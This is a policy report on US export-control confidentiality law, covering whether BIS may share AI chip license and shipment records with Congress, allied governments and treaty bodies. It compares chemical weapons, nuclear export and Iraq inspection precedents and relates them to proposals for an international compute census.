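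Congress also questioned the seller. Huang gave a private interview to members of two House committees on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was due to follow the next day. In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks said that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. This is Meeks's summary, not the transcript. Huang agreed to return and to make other Nvidia staff available. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that Meeks expects more questions in the new year.

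A committee can get information from a company in this way without going through BIS. ECRA's limit on publication does not apply to that information, because it covers only records that the government hands over under section 1761(h)(2). If Nvidia gave a committee its own list of the H200s it had actually delivered to China, the committee could publish the list under its ordinary rules. Foreign governments that share data with BIS have more reason to worry about the committee's power over BIS's own files, because those files can include information obtained under an international agreement.

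## Sharing records with allied governments

Section 1761(h) of ECRA has rules for sharing license information with the public, congressional committees, GAO and other federal agencies, but none for foreign governments. If Japan's trade ministry asked BIS which companies in Southeast Asia hold licenses for advanced AI chips, BIS would have to decide whether giving it the names in confidence counts as "public disclosure". Public disclosure requires the Commerce Secretary to determine that it is in the national interest.

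Read narrowly, section 1761(h)(1) does not restrict transfers to a government that receives records in confidence, because that government is not the public. Under a strict reading, sharing records with any recipient Congress did not list, including an ally, requires the Secretary's determination. No court appears to have decided between these readings, and the Justice Department's 1981 opinion covered only transfers between federal agencies.

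### Whether a foreign government is "the public"

In ordinary English, giving a file to one ministry under a promise of secrecy is not public disclosure. Two BIS rules use similar wording. An order in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 736* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the Secretary's approval before license information may be "publicly disclosed", and a licensing rule on BIS's website restricts making it available "to the public". But both rules still cite the 1979 law, so they are weak evidence of how BIS reads ECRA.

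The last of Congress's five examples of protected information also favors the narrow reading. It covers information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation". A record that the United States furnishes to another government under an agreement thus remains protected from public disclosure, which makes most sense if furnishing it was not itself a public disclosure. But the Secretary might have made a determination before the record was furnished, or "furnished" might refer to information that companies give US officials so that the country can meet a treaty obligation.

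ECRA also requires the President to seek the cooperation of other governments and multilateral organizations in imposing similar controls, according to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. Japan could not easily block server sales to a smuggler's front company if the United States would not name the company. But governments can agree on a list of controlled goods without exchanging company records, so the duty to cooperate does not settle whether the United States can share them.

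One appeals court has treated showing documents confidentially to foreign diplomats as different from publishing them. In August 1995 Madeleine Albright, then the US ambassador to the United Nations, gave a presentation on Bosnian Serb abuses to a closed session of the Security Council, whose members included Russia and China, which were not US allies. Students Against Genocide and several individuals sought the records under FOIA, according to the opinion posted online by FAS (2001), a science policy group. The D.C. Circuit held in *Students Against Genocide v. Dep't of State* (2001) that the government had not lost its FOIA exemption for classified documents by showing them to the Council.

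That case concerned whether an exemption still applied, not whether officials needed permission to show the documents. It would help BIS mainly against a requester who argued that a license record was no longer secret because the Japanese government had a copy.

The first argument for the strict reading comes from FOIA, which gives "any person" the right to request records. That includes a foreign government but not a US federal agency, so a foreign ministry that files a request has the same standing as a newspaper. Section 1761(h)(1) is partly a FOIA exemption, so Congress might also have counted foreign governments as part of the public when it wrote the section. But an agency can attach conditions when it transfers records to another government, which it cannot do with a FOIA release.

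The history also gives the strict reading some support. In 1979 the Senate Banking Committee objected to giving "foreign and domestic competitors of U.S. firms" the value and nature of an export, the parties and the shipping date, according to the Department of Justice. Some governments own or subsidize chip companies and might tell them Nvidia's prices and customers. But the committee was writing about competitors, not governments, and an ally could promise to keep the records from its companies. BIS might never discover a broken promise, though, and could not punish the foreign official who broke it.

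Congress has also named allies as recipients in similar laws. The 2018 act that included ECRA also revised the rules of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of US companies. The U.S. Code forbids CFIUS to make companies' filings public, but one of the exceptions lets the committee's chair, the Treasury Secretary, give information to "any foreign governmental entity of a United States ally or partner". Congress would have had little need for this exception if the ban on making filings public did not also cover sharing them with allied governments.

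In December 2025, Congress did the same for its new controls on US investment abroad in the U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure* (2025). Four months earlier, it had amended ECRA to add the annual licensing report, without mentioning allies.

There are good objections to this comparison. The CFIUS exceptions also cover Congress and other US agencies, which are plainly not the public either. The exceptions seem to serve mostly to set conditions, such as limiting sharing with allies to what national security requires. A law from 2025 is also poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

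A harder problem for the narrow reading of section 1761(h) is that federal agencies that do not enforce ECRA can receive license information only case by case. If the section did not cover sharing with foreign governments, BIS could send the Japanese government a daily feed of license records that it could not send to the State Department. Congress is unlikely to have wanted that.

The narrow reading fits the text better and is probably right for a single record sent in confidence to help catch a smuggler, but it is a much weaker basis for sending an ally a whole database.

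### A route that is safe on either reading

The Commerce Secretary can avoid the dispute by determining that a defined transfer to named governments is in the national interest. The determination lifts the ban that exists under the strict reading. Under the narrow reading no ban applies, but the determination should still give BIS staff the authorization they need under the Trade Secrets Act to share the data.

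Officials might instead rely on a general power in the U.S. Code that lets the Secretary take any other action needed to carry out ECRA, if it is "not otherwise prohibited by law". This reasoning may be circular, because the power covers only actions that no law prohibits, and the Trade Secrets Act prohibits disclosures that no law authorizes. A court might accept the power as sufficient authority, but an employee who could go to prison for an unauthorized disclosure would want clearer authority.

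The State Department's standing determinations for arms exports show how Commerce could share records with allied governments. Both statutes use the phrase "public disclosure" and the same national-interest test. State has approved giving information to foreign governments for law enforcement or regulatory purposes since at least 2004, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2004). State was probably just being careful in making a determination, though supporters of the strict reading can point out that it thought one necessary. Its other determination, on export control regimes, also covers sharing with "other agencies of the U.S. Government", according to the Code of Federal Regulations, even though the Justice Department had already advised in 1981 that the matching words in the export law did not bar transfers between agencies.

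A State Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1993) covers companies' reports of political contributions and commissions in arms sales. Its confidentiality section does not "preclude" giving information to foreign governments for enforcement under international arrangements.

Commerce permits similar sharing in another program that BIS now runs, which reviews foreign technology in US supply chains for security risks. For that program, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of information* (2021) lets the Secretary give a company's confidential papers to an allied government that requests them, as far as national security requires. Commerce could add nearly the same sentence to the EAR, alongside a determination under ECRA.

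The details of the determination would matter:

- The Secretary should sign it personally, because ECRA, unlike BIS's older licensing rule, does not mention an under secretary.
- It should name the governments, the types of record and the permitted uses. State's phrase "law enforcement or regulatory purposes" would cover a count that Japan used to find smuggled chips, but perhaps not one it used to prepare for treaty talks.
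- It should forbid the recipients to pass the records on, and make clear that the Secretary is not approving public release.

A determination for license records would not cover shipment filings, which need separate approval under Title 13.

BIS could also require companies to report the information directly to an ally, so that no US official discloses a protected record. ECRA lets the Secretary attach conditions to licenses, including conditions on foreign companies. A license for a Malaysian data center could therefore require the buyer to report the number and location of its chips to Malaysia's government as well as to BIS. However, a new condition would provide little information about chips that have already shipped, and none about chips that never needed a license.

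### What a foreign partner can expect for its own data

Allies would also send data to Washington. If Malaysia gave BIS the import figures it plans to collect from data centers, section 1761(h)(1)(B)(v) would protect them from FOIA requests in the same way as a license application. This protection does not require a formal treaty, because the provision covers any "international agreement" or "other obligation".

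An exchange of letters that neither side considers binding might not qualify as an agreement or obligation. That probably makes little difference, since Congress's five examples are not a complete list. A foreign government's report of diverted chips would also be information from an enforcement activity. However, the protection applies only to information that BIS obtains under ECRA. An agreement on chip data should therefore mention the US export controls it is meant to support, which would make it harder for a requester to argue that the data came from an unrelated diplomatic exchange.

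The promise to keep a partner government's data confidential has large exceptions. The Commerce Secretary can publish the data after finding that release is in the national interest, and the US Code does not require the Secretary to ask or warn the partner. Officials must also pass the data to US enforcement agencies if it is relevant to a violation, so figures a government supplied for statistics could help prosecutors charge one of its companies.

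Congress is the bigger worry, because a committee has a right to BIS's records, including material from foreign governments. The full committee may publish that material if it finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A foreign government should at least mark what it sends as confidential, because the committee must make that finding only before publishing information "submitted on a confidential basis".

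In an agreement with a partner government, the Commerce Secretary could promise to consult the partner before any release, and the two governments could limit how each uses the other's records. But an ordinary executive agreement could not take away a congressional committee's statutory right to the data.

Section 1761(h) also does not protect American records once a foreign ministry has them. Japanese or Malaysian law would determine whether a journalist in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur could obtain them. Nvidia would reasonably want to know whether that was possible before BIS sent any records.

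### Channels for sharing export control information

The United States has worked with allies on export controls since 1949, when it and its main European allies set up a committee, known as COCOM, to coordinate restrictions on exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A separate committee for China followed in 1952, according to Fergusson and colleagues. Congress also passed a law in 1951 that required countries receiving US foreign aid to comply with US export controls.

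About 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under its standing determination, the State Department may share arms export information in settings that include Wassenaar. BIS's two confidentiality rules have no such exception for dual-use goods, the category that includes AI chips.

*Senate Report 107-10*, on a 2001 export control bill that did not become law, called Wassenaar "arguably" the least effective of the control regimes. Wassenaar's members had not agreed to a "no undercut" rule, under which a member would refuse to sell an item to a buyer if another member had already refused to sell that buyer something similar. Such a rule could work only if governments told one another whom they had turned down.

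For AI chips, notices of license denials would be useful to Japan or the Netherlands if a Chinese company came to them after BIS had denied its supplier a license. The notices would be almost useless for a compute census, because no chips are exported under a denied license. A census would need records of approved licenses, including quantities, which reveal much more about the seller's business.

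Officials may also discuss individual license applications with foreign governments. The 2001 bill would have paused the deadline for deciding an application while officials consulted another government or obtained its assurance about how the buyer would use the goods. The committee evidently considered these conversations a normal part of licensing. Officials could hardly hold them without revealing the buyer's name and something about the item, though they would usually not need to mention the price.

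Laws and regulations are more explicit about sharing several other kinds of company record:

| Records | Who can approve sharing with an ally | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Arms export licenses | The Secretary of State, who has given standing approval | For law enforcement or regulation, or within export control regimes |
| Foreign investment filings | The Treasury Secretary, as chair of CFIUS | Only as far as national security requires, and in confidence |
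| Filings on US investment abroad | The Treasury Secretary | The same |
| Technology supply-chain reviews | The Commerce Secretary | The same, and the ally must ask |
| Chip licenses and end-use check reports | The Commerce Secretary, if ECRA requires approval at all | None that Congress or BIS has written specifically for allies |

The CFIUS law is the most developed of these. It encourages the chair to set up a formal process for exchanging information with allied governments, including regular meetings and data on particular technologies and the companies acquiring them. That is close to what an exchange of chip records would need, but it covers only information that companies file with CFIUS, and a data center that only buys H200s doesn't have to file.

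The 2025 law on investment abroad also lets the Secretary disclose information in the national security interest, which may include publishing anonymized data. ECRA has no such provision. Removing names would do less to protect chip records, though, because so few companies make advanced AI chips.

### End-use checks on foreign soil

ECRA authorizes end-use checks, but it cannot give BIS officers the right to enter a building in another country. They need the buyer's agreement and, in some places, the host government's.

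US officials need Beijing's cooperation to make end-use visits in China. The US and Chinese commerce departments reached an understanding on these visits in 2004, but Beijing later withheld cooperation until 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened Chinese companies with trade restrictions if their government kept blocking visits. Consent to inspections can therefore depend on what the host country's companies stand to lose. Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips had a strong reason to cooperate while Nvidia was shipping them, but they have less reason now that it has stopped.

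BIS already gives some protected information to foreign governments through these checks. Before a visit, it notifies the host government or the company, and it can hardly do so without identifying the site and indicating which goods it wants to see. BIS makes checks in dozens of countries every year, so if each notice to a host government were a "public disclosure", the Secretary would have had to approve a great many of them.

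BIS may be relying on the narrow reading. Another explanation, which would work even on the strict reading, is that Congress, by expressly authorizing the checks, also implicitly authorized officials to disclose what is needed to arrange them. The Justice Department has accepted this kind of necessary implication as authority under the Trade Secrets Act. That authority would cover the buyer's name and a description of the goods, but not the price or the buyer's list of remote customers.

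ECRA does not require BIS to tell the host government what it concluded from an end-use check. The officer's report and rating are enforcement information, so sharing them with the host raises the same confidentiality question as sharing a license. If BIS does not share them, the host may learn only that the company has appeared on BIS's public Unverified List.

A host government has less need to request US records if its officials join the visit, as Singaporean authorities did in the inspection of Megaspeed. Officials who attend can count the servers themselves, and section 1761(h) does not restrict a Singaporean official's notes, which are Singapore's own record. In a compute census, a joint visit would let both governments see the same chips on the same day. They would then need to exchange only what one of them could not see, such as the number of chips the exporter declared.

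Sharing the work would also help BIS with staffing. In its fiscal year 2026 budget request, BIS asked for 18 more export control officers to monitor compliance abroad and almost 200 enforcement agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Even with these hires, BIS could not regularly count the chips in every large data center outside the United States.

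A host government that wants to attract data centers may not look hard for missing chips. An official who learns of a planned visit could also warn the company, which might then borrow servers to fill the racks. BIS can reduce the risk of a warning by giving short notice and withholding the reason for the visit, which is easier when the host government needs to know only the address.

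## How US law has let treaty bodies receive company data

Section 1761(h) of ECRA has no rule for international bodies, so a Commerce Secretary who wanted to send chip licenses to one would have to rely on the general power to release records in the national interest. For chemical weapons, Congress passed a 1998 law that requires the government to give company information to an international inspectorate, and BIS collects that information from industry. The United States has also agreed to report exports of nuclear equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq used supplier countries' sales records to check what Iraq told them.

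### What chemical companies declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets companies make and sell toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Member countries therefore declare what their chemical plants do and admit inspectors. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the system. The OPCW's permanent staff, including the inspectors, is called the Technical Secretariat.

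The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997 but did not pass a law to carry it out until October 1998. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act lets the government require declarations from private companies and make them admit OPCW inspectors, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). In May 1999 the Commerce Department told companies to report their exports of the most dangerous chemicals. The first reports were due that August, and in December the department issued rules on what chemical plants must declare.

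The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no industrial use. Schedule 2 chemicals can be used to make weapons, but also flame retardants and printing ink. Schedule 3 includes bulk chemicals such as phosgene, which the plastics industry uses. A fourth group covers most other organic chemicals, if a plant makes enough of them.

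A company must declare its production of Schedule 1 chemicals only above 100 grams a year, according to BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 metric tons. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* exempts a substance from reporting and routine inspections if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical.

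The paperwork is modest. BIS's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a justification written for the White House budget office and posted on omb.report, lists 654 declarations, reports and notices over a year. About three quarters came from plants in the fourth group. The OPCW inspected 21 US sites, at an average cost to the company of about $12,000 per inspection.

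Inspectors check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody has diverted the chemicals, according to BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. A US government team accompanies the inspectors and may conceal business secrets unrelated to the inspection.

### What goes to The Hague

BIS checks the filings and sends them to the State Department, which forwards them to the OPCW. How much company detail the OPCW receives depends on what the company does, according to BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*. The OPCW receives information on each plant whose production or use of chemicals exceeds a threshold. Companies that only trade in the chemicals also report to BIS, but the OPCW receives their Schedule 2 and 3 trade only as part of a national total.

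Schedule 1 exports are the exception. Under BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*, a company must notify BIS at least 45 days before it exports any quantity to another member country. The notice period is shorter for tiny medical shipments of one toxin. The notice includes the exporter's name, the recipient's name and street address, the quantity in grams, the planned date, the purpose, and the export license number if the exporter knows it. The United States must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the export.

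These notices contain much of what a chip license contains, but not the price. BIS treats them as export control records when someone requests them. BIS's *Confidential Business Information* excludes them from the secrecy provisions of the chemical weapons law and applies the non-disclosure provisions of the Export Administration Regulations instead. ECRA has been the legal authority for those provisions since 2018. The eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* cites both ECRA and the chemical weapons law as authority for the notices.

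The United States already sends record-level export data to an international body while keeping the same data from the American public. BIS's rules on the notices do not mention a national-interest determination. This gives some support to the view that a confidential transfer abroad is not "public disclosure". It is not conclusive, because a treaty requires these transfers and the 1998 law tells the government to provide information to the secretariat in accordance with that treaty, whereas chip data would have no such treaty or law behind it. The practice is also very small, with four notices in the year that BIS counted.

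The exporter must submit the notice separately from the license application, even though the two overlap. BIS does not forward the application, so the OPCW never sees the price or the supporting papers. BIS's two sets of rules differ on what the OPCW receives in the yearly follow-up after the export, with one describing an "aggregate" report and the other a "detailed" declaration of each export.

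### The confidentiality section of the 1998 law

The confidentiality rule, section 6744 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, exempts confidential business information from FOIA but lists who may still receive it. The government must provide information to the Technical Secretariat and to other member countries in accordance with the treaty. This requirement, which ECRA lacks, authorizes the transfer, so an official who makes it has a defense under the Trade Secrets Act. It also makes the transfer subject to the treaty's own secrecy rules.

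BIS defines confidential business information by category, including prices, sales and marketing data, plant designs, and "any commercial sale, shipment or use of a chemical". BIS has identified which boxes on its forms ask for such information, so a company normally does not have to justify keeping each figure secret. For information outside those boxes, the company must explain how release would cause competitive harm.

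Like ECRA, the chemical weapons law also lets the chairman or ranking minority member of a congressional committee obtain the information by asking in writing. Unlike ECRA, it does not let the full committee vote to publish the information, and it forbids members and staff to disclose it unless another law requires or authorizes disclosure. Other federal agencies must receive the information for enforcing this law "or any other law", so a chemical company's declaration could help prosecutors in an unrelated case.

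The U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections* requires the President to send congressional committees a yearly report, in classified and unclassified form, that names every company reporting data under the confidentiality subchapter.

The government can also release information in the national interest, but it has to follow steps that ECRA does not require:

1. The State Department tells the company that submitted the information, and any other company it concerns, that the government intends to release it.
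2. The government waits at least 30 days.
3. If the company objects, the agency must review the objections and give it a hearing.
4. At least 10 days before the release date, the State Department tells the company whether the release will go ahead.

The government may skip the notice for national security or law enforcement reasons. The statute lets it release whole categories of information, but under BIS's regulation, officials decide case by case when someone makes a FOIA request.

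None of these steps applies to routine transfers to the OPCW. A chemical company gets no warning before its declaration goes to the OPCW, though it knows when it files that the information may go there. A similar arrangement for chips would therefore need clear rules at the time of filing more than individual notices.

Officials who knowingly leak protected information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. Congress extended the whole section, with this penalty, to employees of the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, including inspectors from any country. However, OPCW staff are immune from prosecution unless the organization's Director-General waives their immunity.

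### What the secretariat must do with the data

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets secrecy rules. The OPCW secretariat may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It must store data, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant, and its staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there.

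Each country can decide how sensitive its own information is. The OPCW has three confidentiality levels, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", and the United States marks all the plant information in its declarations as at least "protected".

The OPCW may publish only general information about how the treaty is working, unless the country concerned agrees to more. Under the annex, however, the secretariat routinely gives members one another's declarations so that each can judge for itself whether the others are complying. BIS describes this more cautiously, as sharing "certain" confidential information on request. Members, including China, Russia and Iran, must protect US data at the confidentiality level the United States assigned and explain how they handle it if asked.

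A company has little recourse if the OPCW fails to protect its data. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, though the Director-General investigates suspected breaches and can discipline employees. A separate commission hears confidentiality disputes. According to the OPCW, it has up to 20 independent experts, nominated by member countries. It takes cases between a country and the organization, cases between two countries that agree to use it, and cases referred by the conference of member countries. An American chemical company with a complaint would have to persuade the US government to bring it.

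### Leaks and attempted theft

In April 2018 Dutch intelligence stopped four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of electronic equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters. The officers were trying to get into its Wi-Fi network and collect login codes, according to TRT World's *Netherlands says thwarted Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog*. Russia dismissed the accusation as "spy mania".

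The following year, documents did leak from inside the OPCW. The organization had concluded that attackers probably used chlorine in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. Two internal documents that questioned the findings became public, one through WikiLeaks, according to TRT World's *Chemical weapons body defends Syria attack conclusions after leaks*. The OPCW commissioned an independent investigation into possible breaches of confidentiality and released a report on it. The investigators found that two former inspectors had broken their obligations.

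As far as is publicly known, neither case involved a company's declarations. The leaked papers concerned a war crime that had divided the member countries, so people had political reasons to leak them that would not apply to records of a plant's solvent output. But intelligence services would be more interested in records of who buys the most advanced AI chips than in most chemical declarations.

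A funding shortfall is a more ordinary risk. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the organization might suspend operations from January 1 because member countries were late with their dues. The confidentiality annex has no provision covering companies' information if the organization can no longer pay the people who guard it.

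### Reports of nuclear exports

The United States does not have to accept the inspections that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of countries without nuclear weapons. It accepted some anyway, partly to persuade those countries that their companies would not be at a disadvantage. In 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which gives the agency more information and access than its older agreements did. The Senate approved the protocol in 2004, Congress passed the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

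The protocol requires the United States to report each export of listed nuclear equipment and material every quarter. The list includes reactors, parts for uranium enrichment plants, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. Each report gives four facts:

- what the item is;
- how many or how much;
- where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it;
- the date of export, or the expected date.

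The protocol does not require exporting countries to report the price. The IAEA can also ask a country that imports such equipment to confirm what the exporting country reported. If a country says it has no enrichment program and another country reports selling it enrichment equipment, the agency can ask about the discrepancy. This exchange is closer to a count of exported chips than the chemical declarations are, because most of those declarations cover activity at domestic plants.

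BIS's part of the system is in 15 CFR parts 781 to 786. Part 783 sets out what companies must report, part 784 covers IAEA visits, part 785 covers penalties, and part 786 covers record-keeping. The regulations mainly apply to companies outside the direct authority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense and Energy departments. The commission, rather than BIS, licenses most of the listed equipment for export. As with the chemical notices, companies file a separate report for the treaty, and the government does not copy its license files for the IAEA.

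The 2006 law's confidentiality rule is simpler than the chemical one. It exempts from FOIA everything the government acquires under the law or the protocol, whether or not it is a business secret. It has no provision for releasing information in the national interest with notice to the company. Companies get written notice before an IAEA visit, and the government can seek a warrant if they refuse consent. The protocol requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets under a system that its governing board approves. Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA does not routinely pass one country's declarations to the others.

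The protocol lets the United States withhold more than commercial data. It does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, or to associated places and information. The United States decides what falls under this exclusion. Congress reinforced the exclusion in the 2006 law, which forbids the government to declare military or Energy Department sites of such significance or to give the IAEA classified information.

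The exclusion did little harm here because nobody expected the protocol to verify how many weapons the United States had. It would do much more harm in an agreement meant to limit the United States as well as others. If Washington could leave out any data center with national security significance, other governments would probably claim the same right, and the data centers they left out might be the ones that mattered most.

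### Suppliers' records and the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected everything except the nuclear program, which the IAEA handled. Iraq's declarations were incomplete, so the inspectors asked the governments of supplier countries what their companies had sold to Iraq.

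The most useful answers concerned growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had denied producing biological weapons. The records showed that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in the late 1980s, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes, and UNSCOM pressed it on the difference. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and in August, after a senior official defected, it admitted putting them into weapons.

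The records were good evidence that the declaration was false, but they did not show where the missing material had gone. Iraq said that it had used or destroyed the rest. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of biological weapons. A gap between what sellers shipped and what a buyer can account for may therefore mean a hidden stockpile, bad records or undocumented destruction, and the same would be true of missing chips.

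In 1996 Security Council Resolution 1051 made the reporting systematic by requiring every country to notify a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit of planned sales of listed dual-use goods to Iraq. Iraq had to report its purchases too, so inspectors could compare the two sets of notices and look for the goods. The requirement came from the Council, whose binding decisions apply to all UN members, rather than from a specific act of Congress like the chemical weapons law.

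Nobody could check the notices on the ground between December 1998, when the inspectors left Iraq, and November 2002, when they returned. The notice system also could not detect smuggling, because smugglers don't file notices. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had illegally imported 380 rocket engines.

Resolution 1051 required the inspectors to keep the information confidential, as far as their duties allowed. UNSCOM and its successor generally did not publish suppliers' names, partly because they needed companies to keep talking to them. But in December 2002 Iraq gave the Council a declaration of about 12,000 pages that named its past suppliers. The five permanent members received the full text, while the ten elected members got a version without the names and other sensitive parts. Within days the Berlin newspaper *die tageszeitung* published the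 names of companies, including German and American ones.

The protection of UNSCOM's own information was also in doubt. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. Iraq had long made this accusation, and the reports made it harder for UNSCOM to claim that it collected information only for disarmament. A body that counted chips would face the same suspicion if one government's intelligence service had special access to its files.

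### Comparing the arrangements with chip exports

In both the chemical and nuclear arrangements, Congress passed a law, the treaty defined the data, the recipient accepted a duty of secrecy, and companies knew in advance what they would have to report. The Iraqi arrangement also had defined data and a secrecy duty, but it relied on the Council's authority instead of a US statute on confidentiality.

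| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear exports | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority for sending the data | The treaty and the 1998 law | The protocol and the 2006 law | Security Council resolutions |
| Company data | Plants' activities; each Schedule 1 export; national totals for other traders | Each export of listed equipment | Past sales on request; planned dual-use sales from 1996 |
| Receiver's duty of secrecy | The treaty's confidentiality annex | An article of the protocol | Resolution 1051 |
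| Other governments' access | Yes, under the treaty's rules | Not routinely | Not routinely |
| Notice to the company | Before a national-interest release | Before a visit | None under the resolution |

Unlike the voluntary exchanges in the Wassenaar Arrangement, all three made reporting an obligation. None of them handled anything quite like chips, though.

Although exported chips are numerous, they would produce fewer license records than there are chemical declarations. BIS approved the sale of almost 880,000 H200-class chips to China in only 21 applications. Chips are harder to track after export, however. Reactor vessels and chemical plants stay where they are installed, but a company can truck a rack of servers to another country within days, making a report of the intended place of use wrong. A list of chip exports would need frequent updates or inspections to stay useful.

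Chip sales are also harder to anonymize. The chemical rules protect trading companies by adding their exports into a national total, but a total for H200s would include only Nvidia's sales. The nuclear format leaves out the price, but in a chip report the model number would still identify Nvidia, and the quantity and location might identify the customer. A chip agreement could use computing power instead of model numbers, but this would only partly hide the seller, since two US companies make most of the advanced chips sold abroad.

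The third difference is that Congress would have less political reason to accept exposing chip companies' data, particularly if the recipients included China. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 countries declare their own plants, so each exposes its industry about as much as its competitors do. BIS also told the budget office that if the United States failed to report, other members could restrict trade with American chemical companies. The most sensitive chip sales data would come mainly from the United States, and other countries would find it hard to threaten a boycott of processors they are trying to buy.

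The nuclear export reports are the better model for chip reporting, because a few supplier countries report on sales to many buyers and the IAEA keeps the reports largely confidential. But the United States agreed to that reporting to stop other countries from acquiring weapons it already had. American companies lost little by reporting a few reactor parts, while a chip report would show a rival or a foreign government much of what the world's largest chip designer sells and to whom.

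## Whether these limits would block a multilateral compute census

Proposals for international AI agreements usually include a register of AI chips, and most would have each government list the chips on its own territory. BIS's export records would mainly help to check what other countries declare, so Section 1761(h) of ECRA is a bigger obstacle to checking a census than to taking one. The difficulty in counting chips inside the United States is that no federal agency is known to keep a list of them.

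### What governments would hand over

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing an AI agreement, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. One of the seven is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

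Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would send the register to a new technical body, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. They would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. National authorities would also collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and international inspectors could check samples of those records.

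Other proposals differ in who reports and how much governments see:

- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that data center operators register their chips with a central regulator and that inspectors check a random sample. They think a registry could be ready in under a year.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has chip makers report production volumes and sales records to an international body. Inspectors would compare the reports with customs and shipping papers.
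- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied registry that logs each transfer of an advanced chip by a unique ID. Governments could also share limited, aggregated information about data centers.

Few of these papers deal with US confidentiality law. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions". Scher and colleagues would require the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, and they cite the 1998 chemical weapons law as a precedent for binding American companies to a treaty.

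In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note that agencies do not publish shipment filings and suggest that BIS could let accredited private auditors see the relevant ones on a secure platform. Because an auditor is not a federal agency, BIS would probably need approval from the Census Director or the Commerce Secretary first.

Export records would help most with chips whose owners are unknown. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. BIS licenses list buyers, so the records could identify some of these owners.

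### An example: a license for 75,000 chips

Suppose BIS lets a seller export 75,000 H200s to one Chinese cloud company with two data centers. BIS approved that number for several real buyers, as Hindustan Times reported. The other numbers here are invented:

| Record | Who holds it | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| License | BIS | Up to 75,000 |
| Shipment filings | Census Bureau, with copies at BIS | 30,000, before the seller stopped shipping |
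| Buyer's inventory | The buyer, and the Chinese government if it asks | 28,000 |
| End-use check | BIS | 12,000, at one of the two data centers |

Counting the license as a delivery would add 45,000 chips that never left the seller, making the total 2.5 times the number shipped. The mistake matters more when the census compares countries. The buyer's inventory is 28,000 chips, so 47,000 would appear to be missing, when the real gap is 2,000. One government might then accuse another of hiding a large data center because a license was only partly used.

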